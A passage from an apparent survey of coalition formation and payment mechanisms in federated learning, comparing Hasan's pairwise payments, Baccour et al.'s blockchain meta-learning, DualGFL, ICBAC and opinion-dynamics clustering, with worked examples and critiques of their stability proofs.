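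Hasan combines a clustering algorithm with the clients' own moves. The server proposes an approximate solution, and clients then move until none wants to. The moves only raise the potential, so the final partition respects at least as much weight as the proposal. If the algorithm guarantees a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible weight, the stable partition $\hat\Pi$ that results satisfies

$$SW(\hat\Pi) \ge \alpha\,\bigl(SW(\Pi^*) - R(\Pi^*)\bigr) - 2(1-\alpha)\,C$$

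In the four-client example, the server keeps nothing, so with $\alpha = 2/3$ the formula gives 16 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 × 4 = 8, exactly the welfare of the grand coalition. The guarantee therefore cannot be improved in general, but it is weak when many clients are incompatible and $C$ is large.

Reaching a stable partition can also take a very long time. Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, show that finding one Nash-stable or individually stable partition is as hard as any problem in a large class of local search problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. A stable partition would be easy to find if members could also stop a partner from leaving, but then the federation would hardly be voluntary.

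### The CIFAR-10 study

Hasan tested the mechanism on CIFAR-10 with four simulated clients, and preregistered the protocol before the main runs. The study had five instances, each from a different random seed. The clients had very uneven mixes of image classes, and each had between 800 and 3,200 images. They also differed in how likely each upload was to reach the server, from 60% to 95%. Each coalition trained its own copy of a convolutional network for 20 rounds. The network had about 137,000 parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

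Hasan trained all 15 possible coalitions on every seed, five times each to set the payments and 20 more times each as an independent check, for 1,875 runs in total. A coalition's benefit was proportional to its size and to how far its model's accuracy exceeded 10%, the accuracy of guessing. The multiplier was 10 in the main setting, so a coalition of two with 60% accuracy would be worth 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 10 before costs.

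The server set the pair values by estimating how much a pair's validation accuracy improved when the two clients trained together. A computer then simulated the clients' moves, using the estimated surpluses and payments.

| Arrangement | Seeds | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 15 partitions | 5 | 20.72 |
| Pairwise payments, after clients stop moving | 5 | 20.72 |
| Every client alone | 5 | 20.12 |
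| Clusters chosen by IFCA | 5 | 18.23 |
| Grand coalition | 5 | 15.26 |
| Equal sharing, best Nash-stable partition | 2 | 21.14 |

IFCA is a standard clustering method that alternates between assigning clients to clusters and training a model for each cluster. It doesn't account for costs or payments. The figure for equal sharing covers only the two seeds where a Nash-stable partition existed, so it isn't comparable with the others.

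The pairwise payments led to the best partition on every seed. That partition was the only stable one, with or without refusals, and the simulated clients reached it in at most four moves from every starting point tested. On the other three seeds, equal sharing had no Nash-stable partition, and the clients kept cycling through partitions.

But on three of the five seeds, the best partition had every client alone. The mechanism paid nobody to cooperate on those seeds, and the server could have got the same result without it. On the other two seeds, one pair formed and the other two clients stayed alone. The whole advantage over local training comes from those two seeds, where it averages about 1.5, compared with 0.60 (3%) across all five. The study is good evidence that forcing everyone into one model can be wasteful, since the grand coalition's welfare was 26% below the optimum. It is much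 weaker evidence on whether payments can sustain cooperation, because little cooperation was worthwhile.

The clients also received almost none of the welfare. When everyone works alone, the server keeps all of it, and on the two seeds with a pair, it kept 92% and 96%. With $\delta$ that high, the theory guarantees only that the best stable partition achieves at least 8% and 4% of the optimum, so the guarantee doesn't explain the good results. The guarantee for approximate clustering doesn't explain them either, because the negative pair values added up to 8.46 on average, which makes the bound negative at $\alpha = 0.7818$.

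The server's large share also makes the comparison with equal sharing uneven. A client that works alone under equal sharing keeps its whole surplus, so a coalition has to offer more than that to keep it. Under Hasan's payments, a client gets nothing alone, and a small positive payment is enough to keep it in a coalition. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's theorem implies that equal sharing would also have had an individually stable partition on all five seeds.

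Hasan tried to give the clients more by multiplying the upper limits on positive pair values by 50. The server's share fell to 52% and 54% on the two seeds with a pair. On one seed, the higher payments drew clients into a worse partition, with a price of stability of 1.18. On both seeds, the independent check suggested that the pair would cost the server about 1 unit more than it brought in. Paying out nearly all of the estimated surplus leaves no margin for errors in the estimate.

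### When the benefit is low

In a second setting, Hasan cut the benefit of accuracy to a fifth and left the costs unchanged. On two seeds, one client had a negative surplus on its own, which breaks an assumption of the model, so Hasan excluded those seeds. On the other three, the price of stability was 1.29, 1.23 and 1.04. In the worst of these, the best stable outcome had 22.5% less welfare than the best possible outcome.

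In all three cases, the surplus retained at the optimum was 1.24 to 2.32 times the welfare. The payments would not have covered the clients' total costs, so at least one client would have had negative utility and left. The best partition included coalitions whose total surplus made them worth forming, but the server had given their members negative pair values. The theory does not bound the loss in this case.

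The best partition was also uncertain. When Hasan resampled the training results at random, the same partition came out best in only 29.5% to 55% of the samples, compared with 69% to 100% in the main setting. Exact enumeration finds the best partition for the estimated surpluses, which may not be the best for the real ones.

The sign of each pair value matters most, because it decides whether a member accepts a newcomer. The estimates from five runs had the right sign for 27 of the 30 pairs, judged against the 20 independent runs, and the three errors all rated harmful pairs as helpful. A method that needs less computation, which compares the directions of the clients' gradients, got 18 right and rated 12 harmful pairs as helpful. A server that used it would encourage many partnerships that make the models worse.

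### What the server has to know

Checking the budget exactly requires the surplus of every possible coalition. With four clients and this small network, training took about two hours per seed. Ten clients could form 1,023 coalitions, and training them all would take more than five days at the same speed per run and with the same number of repetitions. Training only single clients and pairs would cut the number to 55, which is enough to estimate which pairs help each other but not to check the budgets of larger groups.

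The server can check the budget without listing every coalition if no pair value is negative and the surplus has diminishing returns, meaning that a client adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one within it. Diminishing returns are plausible when clients hold similar data but may fail when one client supplies classes that the others lack, which is when choosing partners carefully matters most. The method also needs a way to estimate any coalition's surplus with little computation.

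Hasan assumes that the server knows or can estimate the benefits and costs, and describes the scheme as a way to allocate incentives, not to make clients truthful. Since each transfer refunds the client's cost, a client has a reason to exaggerate it. In the first example, the client with a cost of 3 could claim 4. The apparent surplus would fall from 4 to 3, which still covers the two payoffs of 1.5, so the server would pay the extra 1 and keep nothing. The client's real gain would rise from 1.5 to 2.5.

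Asking clients how much they value each other would not be a simple remedy. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Fractional Hedonic Games* (2017) proves that when players' values can be any numbers, no method that always makes honesty the best choice can guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest total utility. Hasan's clients would report costs instead of how much they value each other, so this result doesn't rule out a truthful version of the payments. A server might restrict what clients can report, or pay them an information rent as in contract menus, but either would change the budget.

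The payments also treat partners equally whatever they contribute, so after the server has refunded their costs, a client with 3,200 images and one with 800 get the same amount from their partnership. This equal split guarantees stability, but a large client that could sell its own model would want more. The server would then have to subtract the value of that outside option from the surplus before dividing it.

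Finally, the game is hedonic only if coalitions don't affect one another. If the server lacks the capacity to run many models at once, or if rival coalitions sell competing services, a client's payoff depends on the whole partition and the potential argument no longer applies as it stands. Hasan leaves these cases open, along with larger federations, other kinds of data and other degrees of difference between clients. Designers of wireless and edge systems have also used hedonic games, usually with stability rules made for one architecture.

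## Coalitions and prices combined in wireless, edge and blockchain systems

In Hasan's scheme, one set of payments determines both what clients earn and whom they want to train with. In wireless and edge systems, devices usually form coalitions first, and a leader then sets prices or picks winners. For example, Chu, Li and colleagues (2023) let devices form coalitions around edge servers, which combine nearby devices' updates before passing them on to the cloud. The cloud then leads a Stackelberg game in which it sets each edge server's reward. They report accuracy gains of up to 3% on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

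If the problem is split, the devices may never stop switching coalitions, and their coalitions may no longer suit them once the prices change.

### Devices that choose a coalition

In *A Blockchain-based Reliable Federated Meta-learning for Metaverse*, Baccour, Erbad and colleagues (2024) design a system for shared virtual worlds, where each user needs a model for a task that keeps changing. The devices use federated meta-learning, which trains a good common starting point instead of a finished model. Training minimises the average of $f_i(\theta - \beta\nabla f_i(\theta))$, which is device $i$'s loss $f_i$ after one training step of size $\beta$ on its own data, starting from the shared parameters $\theta$.

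A service provider plays the part of the server. It splits the devices into a fixed number of coalitions, four in the tests, and in each it appoints one device, the head, to combine the updates. It favours heads with a good reputation and a tight deadline. The devices then choose their coalitions. In simplified notation, device $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = I\left(S_i + x_i\,\frac{n_i}{N}\right) + J\bar H - e_i$$

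Here $I$ is a "competition" reward that the provider sets for the coalition, and $S_i$ measures how similar the device's data are to the head's, with a maximum of 1. The device's speed $x_i$ is scaled from 0 to 1 over the range available in the coalition. The device holds $n_i$ of the coalition's $N$ examples and spends $e_i$ on energy. $J$ is a reputation reward, and $\bar H$ is the average reputation score of the coalition's members. The formula includes rewards and energy but has no term for the model, although every device in this system has requested a model.

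A device builds reputation by reducing the coalition's loss and by finishing early. Work for heads with similar tasks counts for more. The score $H$ is meant to be below 0.5 for members under a threshold the provider sets, 0.5 at the threshold, and 1 for the best member of the coalition. The published formula contains $\log(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ runs from 0 to 1.72, so it is undefined for the best members. Changing the minus to a plus gives the intended range. Baccour and colleagues also weight round $k$ by $0.7^k$ to favour recent work, but this favours older work unless $k$ counts backwards from the present.

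### One switch in numbers

Suppose a device is in coalition P with three others and considers moving to coalition Q, which has four members. Every device holds 100 examples. The rewards are $I = 10$ and $J = 5$ in both coalitions, and the energy cost is $0.02\,n_ix_i^2$. The device's reputation score is 0.5, and the average is 0.9 among the other members of P and 0.75 among the members of Q. The device's data are much more like those of Q's head than those of P's head. In the table, the device picks its best speed in each coalition, 0.625 in P and 0.5 in Q.

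| Part of the utility | Staying in P | Joining Q |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the head | 0.3 × 10 = 3.00 | 0.7 × 10 = 7.00 |
| Speed and data | 0.625 × 100/400 × 10 = 1.56 | 0.5 × 100/500 × 10 = 1.00 |
| Reputation | 0.8 × 5 = 4.00 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.50 |
| Energy | −0.78 | −0.50 |
| Total | 7.78 | 11.00 |

The device moves and gains 3.22. Each existing member of Q loses about 0.53, because the newcomer lowers the average reputation and reduces each member's share of the data, but the members cannot block the move. Baccour and colleagues call this a selfish decision. Each device repeats the comparison until no device can gain by moving.

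### Why the switching may never stop

Baccour and colleagues state that their algorithm always converges to a Nash-stable partition. They argue by contradiction that if the final partition were not Nash-stable, some device could gain by moving, so the algorithm would not have finished. This shows that the partition is stable if the algorithm stops, but not that the algorithm always stops.

The process is not guaranteed to stop. Suppose two coalitions have fixed heads, A and B, and devices 1 and 2 choose which to join. A, B and device 1 each have a reputation score of 1, and device 2 has a score of 0.5. All four hold the same amount of data and run at a speed of 0.2, and both rewards are 5. Similarity and energy are the same everywhere, so the table omits them.

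| Devices 1 and 2 are | Device 1 | Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With different heads | 5.50 | 4.25 |
| With the same head | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Device 2 gains 0.25 by following device 1 to share in its reputation. Device 1 then gains 1 by leaving, device 2 follows again, and the cycle never ends, so no arrangement of the two is Nash-stable. Hasan's pair payments prevent such cycles because each move raises a potential function, whereas under an average reputation, sharing a coalition helps the weaker device and hurts the stronger one.

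Baccour and colleagues mention a remedy, which they credit to earlier work by Ng and others. They present it as a way to save computation and leave it out of their algorithm. The system records every coalition a device has belonged to and bars the device from rejoining any of them. The switching must then end, because there are finitely many coalitions and a device can join each only once. With 36 active devices, as in the tests, each device could belong to about 34 billion coalitions, so this limit alone does not guarantee that the switching ends quickly.

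It doesn't promise Nash stability either. In the example, let device 1 start with A and device 2 with B:

1. Device 2 joins A and device 1.
2. Device 1 leaves for B.
3. Device 2 follows it to B.
4. Device 1 wants to go back to A alone, but it started there, so the rule forbids the move.

Switching stops with device 1 getting 4.50, even though it could get 5.50 in another coalition. The rule guarantees only that no device can gain by joining a coalition it has never been in.

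### Setting the reward afterwards

Once the coalitions have formed, the provider plays a separate Stackelberg game with each of them. It sets $I$, and each device then chooses its speed. With an energy cost of $\kappa n_ix_i^2$, where $\kappa$ is the cost per example at full speed, the best reply is

$$x_i^* = \frac{I}{2\kappa N}$$

up to the device's limit and subject to the deadline. This is the reply from Sarikaya and Ercetin's game, with $I/N$ in the role of the price per example. The device's own data cancel out, so a device with 1,000 examples runs no faster than one with 100. For a given reward, devices in a coalition with more data run more slowly.

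The provider's utility is its gain from reliable devices finishing well before the deadline, minus what it pays. Baccour and colleagues claim that the equilibrium is unique because this utility is concave in $I$. They check concavity separately for devices that adjust their speed and for devices held at a limit, but not at the reward where a device switches from one condition to the other. The slope can jump upwards there, which would allow more than one peak.

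A bigger problem is that devices choose coalitions at one reward, and the provider then changes it. A device receives part of its payment, $I S_i$, however slowly it runs, so the provider has a reason to cut $I$ once similar devices have gathered. Suppose it cuts Q's reward from 10 to 5 after the switch described above. The device's utility falls from 11.00 to 7.13, less than the 7.78 it could get by returning to P. A partition that was stable at the old rewards may therefore be unstable at the new ones. Devices can switch again in the next round, but neither proof covers the two games together.

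The tests used 40 simulated devices, each holding images from two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and a tiny network with layers of 80, 60 and 10 units. The most relevant comparison for the coalition game keeps the Stackelberg stage and changes only how the groups form.

| How groups form | Profit per device | Time per round | Provider's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices switch coalitions | 2,350 | 10.72 s | 570 |
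| Fixed groups with similar data | 2,350 | 11.67 s | 682 |
| Random groups | 2,337 | 12.68 s | 738 |
| Everyone together | 1,915 | 10.5 s | 760 |

Letting devices switch groups gave the provider the lowest utility of the four schemes, and devices earned no more than in fixed groups. Baccour and colleagues attribute the provider's higher utility under fixed and random groups to slower, cheaper devices. With switching, rounds were 8% shorter than in fixed groups, and the personalised models were more accurate. Across all the schemes they compared, they report up to 10% better training performance.

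With the formula and parameters listed in the paper, a device running at top speed would spend about 0.0000004 on energy per round, against rewards of several units. Every device would then run at top speed whatever the reward. But the schemes differed in speed, so the simulation probably used other values.

The system stores reputations and payments on a blockchain, a record that many computers hold jointly so that no one of them can alter it. In a test where some devices skipped part of their training, performance was up to 5% better with the blockchain. The version without it assumed that dishonest devices' records had been raised to the maximum, so the test measures the harm of tampering, which other secure records might also prevent. The blockchain also can't verify that a contribution was true when it was recorded. Each device calculates and submits its own figure for how much it reduced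 the loss, though Baccour and colleagues expect bad models and late updates to expose false claims.

### Coalitions that bid: DualGFL

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DualGFL*, replace the posted reward with an auction. Each coalition consists of one edge server and some clients, and coalitions compete to train in each round. Client $i$'s utility in coalition $S$ is

$$U_i(S) = \frac{d_i}{\sum_{j\in S} d_j}\,\hat R(S) - C_i(S)$$

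where $d_i$ is its share of all the data, $C_i(S)$ is its computing and communication cost, and $\hat R(S)$ is a running average of what the coalition has earned when it won. A client therefore cares about its coalition's chances in the auction as well as its own share of the prize.

Each client sends the central server a ranking, rather than clients switching coalitions one at a time. The server then looks for a Pareto-optimal partition, one where no client can do better without another doing worse. Such a partition need not be Nash-stable. In the earlier table of three clients, keeping clinic C apart from hospitals A and B is Pareto-optimal because any other partition hurts A or B, but C would join them if it could. The server assigns clients to coalitions, so such preferences need not change the partition unless clients can refuse their assignments.

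The algorithm first treats every client as indifferent between all coalitions. It then restores the clients' real preferences step by step, keeping each step only if some partition still gives everyone a top choice. It handles one client at a time, so earlier clients have priority. The algorithm relies on Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein's 2013 theorem, which requires an exact test of whether such a partition exists. The published routine instead puts a client with an edge server if that server is its top choice, without checking which other clients are there. Since a client's payoff depends on those other clients, the theorem doesn't cover the routine as written.

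DualGFL also uses a no-return rule, which sets the value of any coalition a client has already joined to zero. So a client that values an old coalition at 10 and a new one at 1 must rank the new one higher. The partition can be Pareto-optimal only with respect to these altered preferences.

In the auction, each coalition offers a quality level and a price, and requests bandwidth. The server scores each bid as weighted quality minus price, ranks bids by score per unit of bandwidth, and accepts them in that order up to a set number. Chen and colleagues' formula for the equilibrium bid applies to an auction with one winner and no bandwidth limit, but their tests have three winners among nine coalitions. If the coalitions' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coalition with zero cost should ask for 1/9 when there is one winner and 1/3 when there are three. Their formula therefore makes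 coalitions ask for too low a price.

They tested DualGFL over 250 rounds with a small convolutional network. On a strongly non-IID split of CIFAR-10 among 50 clients, the results were:

| Method | Average client utility | Server's total score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 77 | – | 73.5% |
| Auction without coalitions | 188 | – | 73.9% |
| Coalitions chosen at random | 180 | 238 | 66.3% |
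| DualGFL | 421 | 488 | 75.2% |

With 1,000 clients on EMNIST, DualGFL's average client utility was 12.5 times that of federated averaging. Its accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than federated averaging's in the four settings. Quality was measured only by the amount of data, so large coalitions won. Dividing the average quality of a winning coalition by that of a winning client gives about 9.7 members per coalition for DualGFL on CIFAR-10, close to the limit of ten, and 5.6 for coalitions chosen at random. DualGFL's lead over random selection may therefore come from having more clients in each round. Raising the size limit brought in more clients with little data, whom Chen and colleagues call free riders.

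### Paying for marginal contributions

*Reputation-Aware Hedonic Coalition Formation for Efficient Serverless Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2022) describes federated learning without a central server. Devices form clusters under cluster heads, which exchange partly trained models with neighbouring heads, so no single failure can stop the training. A device's utility includes a reward for its marginal contribution. Ng (2023), in *Robust incentive mechanisms for efficient and secure coded edge intelligence*, reports that simulated devices chose clusters in their own interest, regardless of the effect on others, and that the process converged to a Nash-stable partition.

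If the reward is the whole of a device's utility, convergence follows without any no-return rule. Let $v(S)$ be the value a coalition creates after costs, and pay each member what the coalition would lose without it. A device that moves from $S$ to $T$ gains

$$\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\bigr] - \bigl[v(S) - v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

which is exactly the change in the total value of all coalitions. That total is therefore a potential function, like the one in Hasan's scheme, and selfish moves must end at a Nash-stable partition. The argument needs reputations to stay fixed while devices move. If the design instead relies on the no-return rule to stop, the rule by itself would not establish Nash stability.

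Marginal payments can add up to more than the coalition creates. In Hasan's discussion of equal sharing, two clients are worth 4 and 0 alone and 5 together. Marginal payments of 5 to the first and 1 to the second would keep them together, but these total 6 and only 5 is available.

*FedCure* (2025) uses a preference rule based on collective benefit. If devices move between coalitions only when the total benefit rises, the moves eventually stop. The resulting partition is stable only for devices that follow this rule, since a selfish device might still gain by leaving its coalition.

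*Hedonic Coalition Formation Game and Contract-Based Federated Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines coalitions with contracts for connected devices assisted by aerial vehicles. Contract menus can work when devices keep their costs private, whereas Baccour's provider must know those costs to predict the devices' speeds. Any such combination has to guard against more kinds of deviation than a menu alone, because a device might take a contract meant for another type, change coalition, or do both. A menu that keeps devices honest within a fixed coalition may fail when a device can lie and then move to the coalition where the lie earns it the most.

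### Clients that name their friends

In *ICBAC*, Sohani, Kamranfar and colleagues (2026) describe a system for several supply chains, each with its own private blockchain channel and a model for detecting suspicious behaviour by users with legitimate access. Before training starts, each channel lists the others it would like to train with. It doesn't have to give its reasons, which organisations may not want to reveal. The system involves no payments, and the channels form coalitions only once.

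The lists make a graph, with an arrow from each channel to each friend it names. Two channels belong to the same coalition if each can reach the other by following arrows. If A names B, B names C and C names A, the three form a coalition, even though no two of them name each other. If D names A but nobody names D, D trains alone.

Sohani and colleagues claim that the coalitions are core-stable and that no channel gains by lying. Both claims hold if each channel wants as many friends as possible in its coalition and, among coalitions with equally many, as few others as possible:

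- **Core stability.** Any breakaway group contains some members whose friends in the group all come from their own old coalition. To have as many friends as before, they must bring along all their friends from that coalition, who must bring theirs, until the whole coalition has joined. Those members then have the same friends as before and at least as many others, so they gain nothing.
- **Honesty.** A friend shares A's coalition only if it can reach A, and A's own list has no effect on that. A therefore can't bring in a friend by lying, and leaving out a friend only risks losing it.

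This argument covers the rule that forms the coalitions, which Baccour's does not, and no proof that switching ends is needed because there is no switching. The partition is not Nash-stable, since D would like to join the other three. This suits competing firms, which need the right to refuse new members.

The assumption about preferences is a strong one for non-IID data. If 20 channels form a circle in which each names only the next as a friend, all 20 end up in one coalition, and each trains with one friend and 18 channels it did not choose. The assumed preferences imply that every channel prefers this to the alternative of being alone, but a channel whose model suffers from the other 18 would not. Sohani and colleagues tested the blockchain's performance and anomaly detection, and report that detection worked with both IID and non-IID data.

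### Coalitions without choices

Some methods use the word "coalition" for groups that nobody chose. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (El Hanjri, Abouaomar and colleagues, 2026) groups smart water meters by the similarity of their trained models. It borrows a model of how opinions converge when people listen only to those who already roughly agree with them. Each meter's "opinion" is its list of model parameters. The server repeatedly replaces each opinion with the average of all opinions within a set distance of it, and meters that end up with the same opinion form a coalition.

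Suppose each model is a single number, the four clients have 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the distance limit is 1.5. After one step the numbers are 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 10. After a second step they are 2, 2, 2 and 10, and they no longer change. The first three clients form a coalition and the fourth is alone.

On real water-consumption data, the groups settled within ten steps. The average forecasting error was up to 54% lower than with federated averaging and up to 24% lower than with Per-FedAvg, which personalises the shared model. The method has no client utility, payment or right to leave. Once the groups settle, averaging no longer changes the numbers, but clients might still want to move.

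The server also combines the groups' averages into one shared model, and every client starts the next round from it. A client's coalition therefore affects how much its update counts but not which model it receives, so a client choosing its own coalition would have little reason to care who its partners are. Clients with similar models may also be unwilling to work together. For example, two rival shops on the same street may have nearly identical customers, and so be put in the same cluster, but not want to help each other. Clustering can suggest which clients would benefit from training together, but whether they would agree depends on costs, payments and alternatives, which can't be inferred from their models.
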